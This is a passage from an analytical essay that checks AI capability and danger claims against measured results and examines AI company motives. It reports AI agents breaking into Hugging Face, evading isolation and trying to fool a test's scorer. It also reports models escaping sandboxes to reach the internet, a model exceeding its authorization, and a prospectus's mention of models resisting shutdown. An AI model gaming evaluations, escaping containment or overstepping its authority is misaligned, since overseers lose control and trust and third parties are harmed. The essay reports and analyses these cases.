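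Memory also distorts the sample. Brown and Michael observe that people tend to revise their memory of what they expected so that it matches what happened. The 1958 perceptron looked like plain hype in 1975 but looks like a premature success today.

Past disappointment should still make people cautious about a claim they can't check, but it matters much less once they can test the claim. Suppose someone judges from the field's history that a new claim about an AI system's ability has only a 10% chance of being true. They then test the system, using a test that systems with the ability pass 90% of the time and systems without it pass 5% of the time. Out of a thousand such claims, 90 of the 100 true ones would pass, and so would 45 of the 900 false ones. A pass therefore raises the chance that the claim is true from 10% to about 67%. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would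 raise it to about 97%.

No such test exists for a forecast about a system that nobody has built, so the record of missed dates deserves more weight. It is a reason to distrust confident predictions that AGI will arrive in a particular year, whether the forecaster promises abundance or warns of extinction. Confident predictions that AGI won't arrive deserve equal distrust, since Rutherford's mistake was also about timing.

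## Predictions and danger claims checked against results

Readers have less need to guess at a speaker's motives or argue about precedents when a claim has a date and somebody has measured what happened. Hype is then the gap between the claim and the outcome. Measuring that gap requires the speaker's exact words, a deadline, and a measurement of the outcome, preferably by someone who doesn't work for the speaker. Few claims about AI come with all three, and claims about danger usually have fewer of them than claims about capability do.

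### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei made the best-known checkable forecast at the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025. Speaking of a world in which AI writes 90% of code, he said, "I think we will be there in three to six months", or between June and September 2025. He said less firmly that AI might be "writing essentially all of the code" in twelve months, though programmers would still have to specify what it should build (Fortune, 2025).

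Nobody measures what share of the world's code AI writes, but the partial figures were far below the 90% Amodei had forecast in March 2025. In April, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, put the share in his company's repositories at perhaps 20 or 30%. Commentators who looked back in November judged the forecast a failure. In October, Amodei had said it had come true inside Anthropic and at some of the companies it worked with, a limit he had not stated in March.

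Anthropic's figures for how much of its own code AI writes also don't match well. In January 2026, Fortune (2026) quoted Boris Cherny, who runs the company's programming tool Claude Code, as saying that AI generated "pretty much 100%" of Anthropic's code. That June, Anthropic reported in *When AI Builds Itself* that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its products and systems in May. Both figures come from the company that sells the tool. The later one is lower, but the two may measure different things, and "over 80%" sets no upper limit.

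The forecast was far too high for the world as a whole. It was also premature for Anthropic, whose published figure was still only "over 80%" eight months after the deadline. But Anthropic's share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, so someone who dismissed the forecast as sales talk and expected little change at the company would have been much further off about it than Amodei was.

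Amodei made a stronger forecast at Davos in January 2026, when he said AI might do most or all of a software engineer's work, from start to finish, in six to twelve months. The twelve months end in January 2027.

### One model, two scores

When OpenAI launched its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it claimed that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3". The claim was about the present, so it had no deadline. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Players get no instructions and have to work out each game's rules and goal by trial and error. The score depends on how many actions the player uses compared with people, so a system that finishes every game but uses too many actions doesn't get full marks.

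ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives two best scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. A harness shows the model each new position, passes the model's move to the game, and controls what the model can remember from earlier turns.

ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. The model can carry forward notes that it chooses to write, but not its private reasoning. Before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticized the official harness for discarding the model's reasoning after every action and dropping the oldest moves once the record grew too long. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, therefore had to work out the game again from scratch on each turn. Keeping the reasoning and replacing the dropped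 moves with summaries raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

The Provider Adapter harness allows both. ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses because it thinks they measure different things. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games that way. The Provider Adapter harness shows how well a model does with the memory features its maker designed for it, which is closer to how customers use it.

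Astra's results depended more on memory than on reasoning effort. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 96.7% on the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points higher than its score at maximum reasoning on the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* traced how a misleading comparison spread through the press, including TNW's own coverage. Reporters compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses.

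On the Standard harness, which gives the fair comparison, Astra still scored 62.7%, against 7.8% for Sol and 0.4% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's word "saturates" was therefore accurate only on the Provider Adapter harness, but most of the progress it advertised was real. OpenAI also quoted Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, who said that Astra had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark, having beaten the human baseline for efficiency on 96% of levels. That result also came from the Provider Adapter harness. ARC Prize says that it isn't claiming Astra is AGI, and that the benchmark's games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the world.

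### GPT-2 and a danger without a deadline

Danger claims are harder to score, as the earliest famous one from an AI company shows. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2 and said it would not release the full model because of "concerns about malicious applications of the technology", including fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It published a small version first and larger ones over the following months. In August two computer science graduates released their own copy of the full-sized model. OpenAI released the original in November and reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

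People often cite GPT-2 as a false alarm, and judging by the results after nine months, it was. But OpenAI had said that people could misuse the model, not that they would by a particular date, and it described the delay partly as an experiment in how to release such systems. Cheap machine-written spam and fake articles did become common a few years later, with better models. That doesn't vindicate the decision to delay GPT-2, because by most accounts the model wasn't good enough to do much harm.

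### Claude Mythos Preview

According to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*, no major developer judged a system too dangerous for the public again until Anthropic did in April 2026. Anthropic's chief executive had helped to develop GPT-2 at OpenAI, according to the transcript from The Singju Post (2025).

On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. It gave about fifty organisations access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own products first. In *Anthropic's new Mythos model*, Ingram quotes the company as saying that Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic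 also said that the ability would probably spread, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe".

Security experts objected within days, mostly to what Anthropic had left out. Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, pointed out that the company gave no comparison with existing automated tools and no false-positive rate, which would show how often the model reported flaws in sound code. That rate matters because a program that flagged every line of code would find every flaw and be useless. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and David Lie (2026) compared the announcement to a highlight reel. Anthropic had said that its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings in 89% of 198 cases, but this didn't show how many mistaken reports the model had produced. Schneier and Lie noted that similar models also report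 plausible flaws in already repaired code. Even so, they thought Anthropic was trying to act responsibly.

Other critics thought the improvement was smaller than the announcement implied. Marcus wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown* that the demonstration had switched off protections that real software has, that freely available models could do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. Newport relied on a well-known cybersecurity benchmark in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*. Mythos scored 83.1% and Anthropic's earlier model Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, a gain he called solid incremental progress. But the same scores mean that the failure rate fell by about half, from 33.4% to 16.9%, so they can also support describing the improvement as large.

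#### Independent tests

The best evidence comes from the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests advanced models. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded at 73% of the institute's expert-level exercises, in which a model must find and exploit a weakness to retrieve hidden text. No model could complete any exercise at that level before April 2025.

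AISI also ran a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which it estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts. The newer version also completed a second simulation, which the earlier one had never finished, in 3 of 10 attempts.

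With only ten attempts, the rise from three successes to six could be partly luck. The 95% confidence intervals for the true success rate overlap, at about 7% to 65% for three successes and 26% to 88% for six. Luck is a less plausible explanation for completing the second simulation, which no model had done before.

AISI's simulated networks were also easier to attack than many real ones. They had no active defenders, and models started with network access and weren't penalized for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos can attack small, weakly defended systems by itself, and says it can't tell whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This supports Marcus's complaint that the tests were easier than real life, but not the idea that Anthropic invented the danger to get attention.

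OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also completed the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. Schneier and Lie had written in April that there was no reason to think Mythos was unique, and Anthropic had predicted that such abilities would spread. On this measure, both claims proved right within weeks.

#### Findings, fixes and break-ins

Anthropic answered the question about false positives on 22 May. Its *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mythos had found 23,019 possible flaws in more than a thousand open-source projects and had rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Outside security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic's own staff, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. Of those they checked, they confirmed 90.6% as real flaws and 62.4% as high or critical.

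That is a good rate if the checked findings are typical, but Anthropic doesn't say that it chose them at random. Some of its partners' results are more persuasive because the partners had to fix the flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Opus 4.6.

By May, though, developers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Anthropic said many more patches would arrive soon, since the industry usually allows 90 days for a repair. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, found something "fishy" in the data, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it.

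Most of the security flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing have not been fixed. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has kept count from Anthropic's own public records. By September, there were more than 26,000 findings and 202 fixes (VulnCheck, 2026). By November, he had counted 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, or about 0.6% (Infosecurity Magazine, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, 2026).

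Garrity also questioned Anthropic's latest claim that 94.2% of its findings were real. Of the 7,349 entries in the company's public ledger, it had withdrawn 419 and marked 1,654 as duplicates. If only the withdrawn entries count as mistakes, 94.3% of the entries are real. That is close to Anthropic's figure, so the company may have calculated it this way. Excluding the duplicates too, since they can be real flaws but aren't new ones, lowers the share to 72%.

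Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer program cURL, had much worse results. He received 45 reports through Glasswing and analysed 34 of them. Nineteen described no vulnerability, and he confirmed six as low in severity. One project can't represent a thousand, and programmers have inspected cURL more closely than most. But his results are far below 90%, and he is the kind of independent judge that Khlaaf and Schneier had asked for.

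No one has also traced a wave of attacks to flaws found by AI. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) lists 1,061 flaws that people found with AI assistance and reports that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%, about the same rate as for all flaws. VulnCheck sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has an interest in the subject, but no obvious reason to play down the danger.

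These numbers weaken Anthropic's picture of Glasswing as a rescue operation more than its claim about what Mythos can do. An attacker can still find a real flaw that nobody has repaired. Low exploitation is also to be expected while the most capable models are restricted and most of the flaws are secret, so it is too early to say that the warning about severe consequences was wrong. The warning did affect defenders. *Six Months After Mythos, Here's How AI Is Shaking Up Vulnerability Management* (Alspach, 2026) reports that security experts had seen widespread but uneven changes in how companies find and repair flaws.

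In a case from October 2026, researchers at the security company Calif used an AI model to help find two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language behind a large share of the world's websites. After details leaked, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who couldn't install the fix to take their systems offline. London's Metropolitan Police and some Dutch government services did so. About three weeks later, according to ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders*, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins. Some experts thought people had exaggerated the threat, because the attack was much harder to carry out on a live website than in a demonstration.

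Shah (2026), in *can we stop with the vulnerability fear, uncertainty and doubt, please*, worries that alarms like this one will tire defenders out and slow their response to a flaw that really does allow mass attacks. Shah is a security researcher who thinks AI is excellent at finding obscure flaws. A particular warning about AI can be overblown even if AI is as capable as its makers claim.

### The Hugging Face breach

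In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face was not supposed to be a target. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had managed to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents' main aim was to learn how the test's scoring program worked so that they could fool it.

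Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and took no payment from it. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They were less independent than air-crash investigators, but much more independent than a company reporting on itself.

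Nobody can score the breach as a forecast, because it didn't follow from a dated claim, but it is evidence for the goals step of the safety argument. OpenAI wanted the agents to do well at a test, and many of them pursued a good score by means that OpenAI had tried to prevent. The breach is weaker evidence for the control step, because the agents sought a test result, not power over anyone, and OpenAI contained them and later paused some of its training.

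The breach also surprised people who already worried about such events. One investigator, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, described being surprised by the findings and called the breach a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Because the breach surprised worried researchers, it shouldn't count as simply confirming their predictions, even if it makes their worry look more reasonable.

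### Sceptics and outside forecasters

Sceptics' forecasts can also be checked against results. In November 2024 Marcus said that large language models had "reached a point of diminishing returns". The results of AISI and ARC Prize contradict him if he meant that AI systems would improve only slowly from then on. He may have been right if he meant that companies were gaining less from simply training larger models on more text, since many of the gains after 2024 came from training models to reason at length before they answer. In August 2025 Newport asked in *The New Yorker*, "What if A.I. doesn't get much better than this?" This was a question rather than a forecast, but readers could easily take it as a prediction that AI would improve little, which would have been wrong.

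Forecasters with no commercial stake in AI and no public dispute with the industry have also underestimated its progress. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in 2022 in which AI experts gave an 8.6% chance that an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Superforecasters, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, gave it a 2.3% chance. AI systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. In 2026 the institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the median expert in its newer survey was still substantially underestimating progress.

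Even the organizations that test AI models have underestimated their progress. ARC Prize expected AI to remain less efficient than people at its games, but Astra closed that gap within months. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete was doubling every eight months. It revised the estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026, and Mythos and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too. AISI warns that the trend is not a prediction and that its longest tasks are too short to measure the newest models properly.

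*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The scenario, published by the AI Futures Project in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research during 2027, with human extinction as one possible ending. Unlike most warnings of catastrophe, it includes dated predictions for the years in between. In early 2026 the project graded its predictions for 2025 and found that progress on measurable quantities had run at roughly 65% of the predicted speed. At that rate, an event predicted for two years after publication would take about three years. The project was grading its own work, but the result it published was unfavorable to its scenario.

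Amodei and *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred, while most experts, superforecasters and sceptics predicted too little. A reader who assumed that every company forecast was inflated, and so trusted the median expert, would also have been wrong, and very wrong about mathematics.

### The limits of keeping score

| Claim | Made | Deadline | Who measured it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
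| AI will write 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 at the latest | Nobody for all code; Anthropic for its own | Missed |
| Astra "saturates" ARC-AGI-3 (OpenAI) | September 2026 | True already | ARC Prize | True on one harness, false on the other |
| People could misuse GPT-2 (OpenAI) | February 2019 | None | OpenAI | No strong evidence after nine months |
| Models surpass all but the most skilled hackers (Anthropic) | April 2026 | True already | AISI, on undefended networks | Large advance confirmed; no direct comparison with top experts |
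| The consequences "could be severe" (Anthropic) | April 2026 | None | VulnCheck, in part | Not so far |
| Language models have reached diminishing returns (Marcus) | November 2024 | True already | AISI and ARC Prize | False for AI systems overall; arguable for larger training runs |
| *AI 2027*'s predictions for 2025 (AI Futures Project) | April 2025 | December 2025 | AI Futures Project | About 65% of the predicted speed |

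Like the promises of deep hype, the two warnings about harm have no deadline, so they can never be proven wrong. "Could be severe" will be as defensible in 2030 as it was in April 2026, whatever happens in between. Companies that want people to believe their warnings could make them testable by saying what they expect to see and by when.

The table also isn't a fair sample, because journalists remember bold or embarrassing forecasts and nobody keeps a list of the dull ones that came true. Its hits and misses are therefore weak evidence of how reliable AI companies are in general. The evidence also depends partly on the companies themselves. Anthropic supplied both the figures for its own code and the records that Garrity used to criticise it. AISI and ARC Prize ran their own tests but relied on the companies for access to the models.

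Some of the most important forecasts are almost impossible to score, even when they include a date. Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. If extinction happened, nobody would be left to record it, and survival would be only weak evidence against his forecast. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to his view, taken as exactly 10%, and a 50% chance to the view that the risk is zero. If humanity survives the decade, the chance that Hubinger was right falls only to about 47%, because his view also made survival 90% likely.

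A correct forecast about capability supports only the capability step of the safety argument. AISI's tests are good evidence that AI systems are becoming better at breaking into computers, which matters directly for misuse. They provide very little evidence about whether a much more capable system would resist correction, or whether people could stop it. AISI told Mythos to attack the simulated networks, so a perfectly obedient model with the same skills would have got the same score.

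## Company documents and conduct: do the speakers mean it, and who gains?

Tests like AISI's can show whether a company's warning was accurate, but not why the company gave it. People who argue about motive tend to conflate three questions: whether AI leaders believe their warnings, whether they profit from them, and whether the rules they ask for would favour their companies. Answering yes to one doesn't settle the others, since a chief executive could sincerely believe a warning and still profit from it.

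Malone News' *What the AI Panic Is Actually About* (2026) uses the history of American meat inspection as a warning about AI regulation. Congress passed a meat inspection law in 1906, after Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle* had disgusted the public. According to the newsletter, which is partisan, the big Chicago packers had supported federal inspection since 1891 because it let them sell to Europe. They also got taxpayers to go on paying the inspectors, while smaller rivals had to meet the new requirements. The packers did gain from the rules, but their gain is not evidence that the meat was safe.

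### What they said before they had a product

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) gives three reasons to think the leaders are sincere: experts outside the companies are just as worried, the leaders were worried before they had companies, and plots of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first reason, he cites a survey of AI researchers, most of them academics. He also cites Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning. He writes that neither belonged to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn people about AI. The third winner, LeCun, now runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Of the three, the one with the largest commercial stake in AI is the least worried, though three people are a tiny sample.

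Alexander's second reason depends on documents anyone can check. The oldest document records a conversation on 27 October 2013, more than two years before OpenAI existed. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. He met Yudkowsky and three others to discuss the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked on making superintelligent systems safe. MIRI (2014) published a 62-page edited transcript and a summary of the disagreements.

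Alexander says the company leaders were giving "the exact same warnings" before they had companies, but the 2013 conversation doesn't support that, because Amodei mostly took the sceptical side. Yudkowsky described an AI that maximises the number of smiling faces and so fills the universe with them. Amodei and another participant found that kind of failure implausible, and thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the internal state of an AI that only answers questions. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei accepts that nobody can understand exactly what a perception system is doing internally, but doubts that an AI built with such methods would necessarily be dangerous.

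So Amodei took the subject seriously when he had no product and no job in technology, but he didn't yet believe what he says now. A critic could reply that his fear grew as his stake in AI grew.

The evidence from 2017 is a better answer to that critic. *Conversation with Dario Amodei* (jefftk, 2017), from July of that year, described Amodei as a machine-learning researcher concerned about AI risk. He worked at OpenAI and had co-written *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. In a podcast that month, he worried about an arms race between AI developers and hoped they could learn to cooperate. He also hired a lawyer, Page Hedley, as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley gave executives a presentation on how a coalition of laboratories might avoid a "catastrophic" race by working with an international body like NATO. Alexander takes this story from *The New Yorker*, which also reported that Hedley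 remembered Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, repeatedly asking how the plan would help them raise money and win.

Amodei therefore had both his worry and his remedy more than five years before ChatGPT. OpenAI was still a non-profit with nothing to sell, though it needed donors, some of whom, such as Musk, were themselves afraid of AI. Fear may have helped with fundraising even then, but Amodei is much less likely to have invented his fear to sell Claude, Anthropic's chatbot.

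In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely argued that if talk of extinction helped technology companies, the heads of the biggest ones should all be talking about it, but most of them did the opposite. When an interviewer asked Zuckerberg in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, he answered "more hysterical". Jeff Bezos of Amazon called the idea "overhyped" in 2018. Lovely also cites Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*, which describes how Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want politicians to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world. The meeting is good evidence about whether warnings help sales, because Zuckerberg was acting privately on his own judgement of what would hurt his business.

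Altman's record is more mixed. In February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023 he was saying that he didn't think everyone would go extinct, and his 2024 essay doesn't mention extinction. Lovely thinks Altman's warnings faded as investors and regulators put more pressure on him, which is the opposite of what one would expect if the warnings were advertising. A more cynical account also fits these facts. Altman may have used fear to attract the funders and engineers who cared about safety, then dropped it when investors preferred good news.

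Lovely's pattern didn't last, either. In September 2026, Altman and Amodei were both warning about AI's dangers again, just when their companies wanted new funding. This was also two months after the Hugging Face breach, so the timing could reflect real concern about the breach or a wish to attract investors.

### Three employees and a share sale

Employees who resign over safety usually lose money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, although Alexander says refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. OpenAI later withdrew the condition, but Kokotajlo could not have known it would.

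Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. Alexander says Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), Coxon had worked there for no more than four months, so most of what he gave up was probably shares he would have earned by staying. It was still an expensive time to leave, because the company went public two months later.

Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon the next day. Axios quoted him as writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans." He also said that Anthropic still had no plan for keeping a superintelligence under human control. He didn't resign, so he gave up less than Coxon did by speaking out. Still, an advertiser would have had good reason not to mention the lack of a plan. A frightening product may sound powerful, but customers have little reason to be pleased that its maker doesn't know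 how to control the next one.

Townhall, a conservative outlet, concludes that Anthropic's owners are paying for the movement that demands regulation of Anthropic, shortly before a share sale and for the company's benefit. It reports that *The Wall Street Journal* published its exclusive on Coxon eighteen minutes before he posted. The first three accounts to spread his post belonged to people whose groups receive money through a fund that directs donations from Jaan Tallinn, an investor in Anthropic. Coxon also held a scholarship in 2022 from the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, another early investor.

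People who resign in protest often arrange it with a reporter, and Kokotajlo told the Associated Press that he had advised Coxon beforehand. The funding links are a conflict of interest that readers should know about. But Tallinn was giving money to groups that worry about AI years before Anthropic existed, so he may well have invested in the company and funded its critics for the same reason. A plot also seems unlikely because it would have required someone to tell over a hundred million readers that the company was gambling with their lives, and then to call for a halt to the work its investors were about to fund.

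Associated Press' *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026) gives a simpler account. Coxon's aims may have differed from the companies', but the companies saw his post as a chance to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market. This account explains the publicity even if nobody planned the resignation.

### What a warning costs and what it brings

Amodei profits if warnings raise Anthropic's value. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year* (2026) reports that he owns or controls 245 million shares. At the offer price of $83, those shares were worth about $20 billion, and each $1 rise in the share price adds $245 million to their value.

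It is much harder to say whether the warnings did raise Anthropic's valuation. When Hubinger posted in September, people were talking about $2 trillion. By late October some investors had lowered their figure to about $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (Saini and Wang, 2026). The company sold its shares at roughly that valuation, and on 19 November they opened at $111.50, which brought the valuation back to around $2 trillion. It fell and then rose during the loudest weeks of warning in the industry's history, but both movements have other explanations. Investors had just seen some of Anthropic's finances when they lowered their figure, and share prices were falling around the world. Economists would normally look at how a company's share price moved in the hours after a warning, but Anthropic had no public share price in September.

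About 956 million of the 980 million shares sold in Anthropic's IPO were new, so nearly all of the record $81.3 billion went to the company, as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. The founders had agreed not to sell for up to a year. Other employees could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A short burst of publicity would therefore have benefited the company's finances and its ordinary staff more than Amodei personally.

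Anthropic's prospectus, the legal document that describes a share sale to investors, is a useful check on the idea that warnings of danger help sell AI. It has about 94 pages of risk factors. One is a "catastrophic AI-related incident" so costly that the company couldn't insure against it, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. Another is that its models might "resist shutdown" or behave in ways "resembling blackmail". Lawyers list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue over a risk that a company hides but have little reason to sue over one that it exaggerates, so the list doesn't prove that Anthropic believes the warnings. But Anthropic presents danger there as something that could cost investors money, and it describes its prospects by saying that AI will transform every sector of the economy more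 than electricity or the internet did.

Warnings can also hurt the companies legally and politically. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) mentions a lawsuit in which advocacy organisations accuse Anthropic and other developers of knowingly building models capable of catastrophic harm. Each public warning may help the plaintiffs prove that the developers acted knowingly. The warnings also put the companies at odds with President Trump, who dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX".

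The main claim on the other side comes from Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook. He told the Associated Press that calls for caution make the leading companies look like the safest bet, which attracts investors and chip makers and leaves smaller rivals short of money. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, sees another benefit, because she thinks companies are more comfortable discussing extinction than the use of AI in war, where it already helps to kill people. Both explanations are plausible, but neither Rolfes nor Shoker offers measurements to support them.

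### The pauses as signals

Companies' decisions to stop work look like better evidence of belief than their statements do. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the training that prepares its latest models for release, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking skills that month and suspended some riskier training for several weeks. In September one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. At the end of the month Reuters relayed a report that the company had shelved the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it didn't reliably stay within what it was authorized to do in internal tests.

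Economists call an act like this a costly signal if people who mean what they say find it worthwhile and people who are pretending don't. Suppose a pause costs a company *c* in idle computers and delayed sales, but brings it *p* in good publicity and *s* in avoided lawsuits, break-ins and angry customers. A company that believes in the danger also gains *r*, the value it places on making a catastrophe less likely, so it pauses if *p* + *s* + *r* is greater than *c*. A company that is pretending pauses only if *p* + *s* is greater than *c*. Outsiders can therefore tell the two apart only when *c* is between *p* + *s* and *p* + *s* + *r*.

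In an invented example, a pause costs a company $1 billion and brings it $200 million in publicity. If the pause also avoids $300 million in legal and security losses, a company that only pretends to believe its warnings would lose $500 million by pausing, so a pause is good evidence of belief. If the pause avoids $900 million in losses, the pretending company would gain $100 million by pausing, so it would pause too, and the pause is no longer good evidence of belief.

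The September pause looks more like the second case. OpenAI resumed on 1 October, "11 days" after it stopped, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The pause covered training and the company's internal use of its frontier models, so the main drawbacks were delay and idle machines. The security benefit was large. OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them escape and reach the live internet. Any company would want to fix those flaws, whatever it thought about the risk of extinction.

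The pause also had some publicity value. When the Associated Press asked what the companies had to gain from their warnings, OpenAI's spokesperson mentioned the pause. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that on 23 October OpenAI described the resumption, three weeks after it happened.

Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost more, since an unreleased model earns nothing from the public. But businesses may not want to buy an agent that exceeds its instructions. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, made this argument two weeks before the news, in a post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He wrote that the companies face "massive product-liability exposure" if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that after the Hugging Face breach it was "simply good business"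 to give up some power for reliability.

Sacks meant this explanation to be unflattering, and it may be correct. But the companies have that exposure only if their products could enable a seriously damaging attack, so his account of the pauses relies on much of the argument about misuse, though not on the argument about losing control.

Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 is just as ambiguous. He cited safety, and called even a 10% risk of extinction by the end of the decade "unacceptable". Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026) describes the delay as a way to secure more capital for expansion, because OpenAI was seeking $30 billion from private investors. A company that can raise that much privately doesn't give up much by waiting. Saini and Wang expected OpenAI to list by early 2027.

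The 2026 pauses are evidence that the companies take some dangers seriously, but they don't show whether extinction is one of them. A long pause by a company that had no security hole to fix or lawsuit to fear, while its rivals kept going, would be a clear signal, but none of the 2026 pauses fit that description.

### "Go ahead"

Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, four days after Coxon resigned. It proposes three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and OpenAI quickly did the same. The evaluators would get "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Amodei argued that slowing down might gain "an extra year or two" for safety research before models reached critical levels of capability.

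Sacks replied the next day that the two companies *are* the frontier and don't need anyone's permission. "So go ahead," he wrote, adding that if they didn't, everyone would know this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

Sacks had been making the accusation for some time. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), he said in May 2025 that loss of control and mass unemployment were "legitimate things to worry about", but that people were hyping them far beyond the evidence. That October he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In August 2026 he called a plan for federal testing of new models a "DMV for AI", a reference to the offices where Americans queue for driving licences.

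The companies could answer Sacks as they could answer Newport, by saying that a less careful rival would overtake them. Sacks anticipates this by saying that Anthropic and OpenAI have the frontier to themselves. But each would still have to worry about the other, and agreeing to slow down together may break competition law. Amodei acknowledges this in the essay, saying it would help "for antitrust reasons" if the government took part in the discussions. Sacks calls that a request to form a cartel. He is right that an agreement between rivals to hold back their products would normally look like one, but it would also be the only kind of slowdown that didn't put whichever company went first at a disadvantage.

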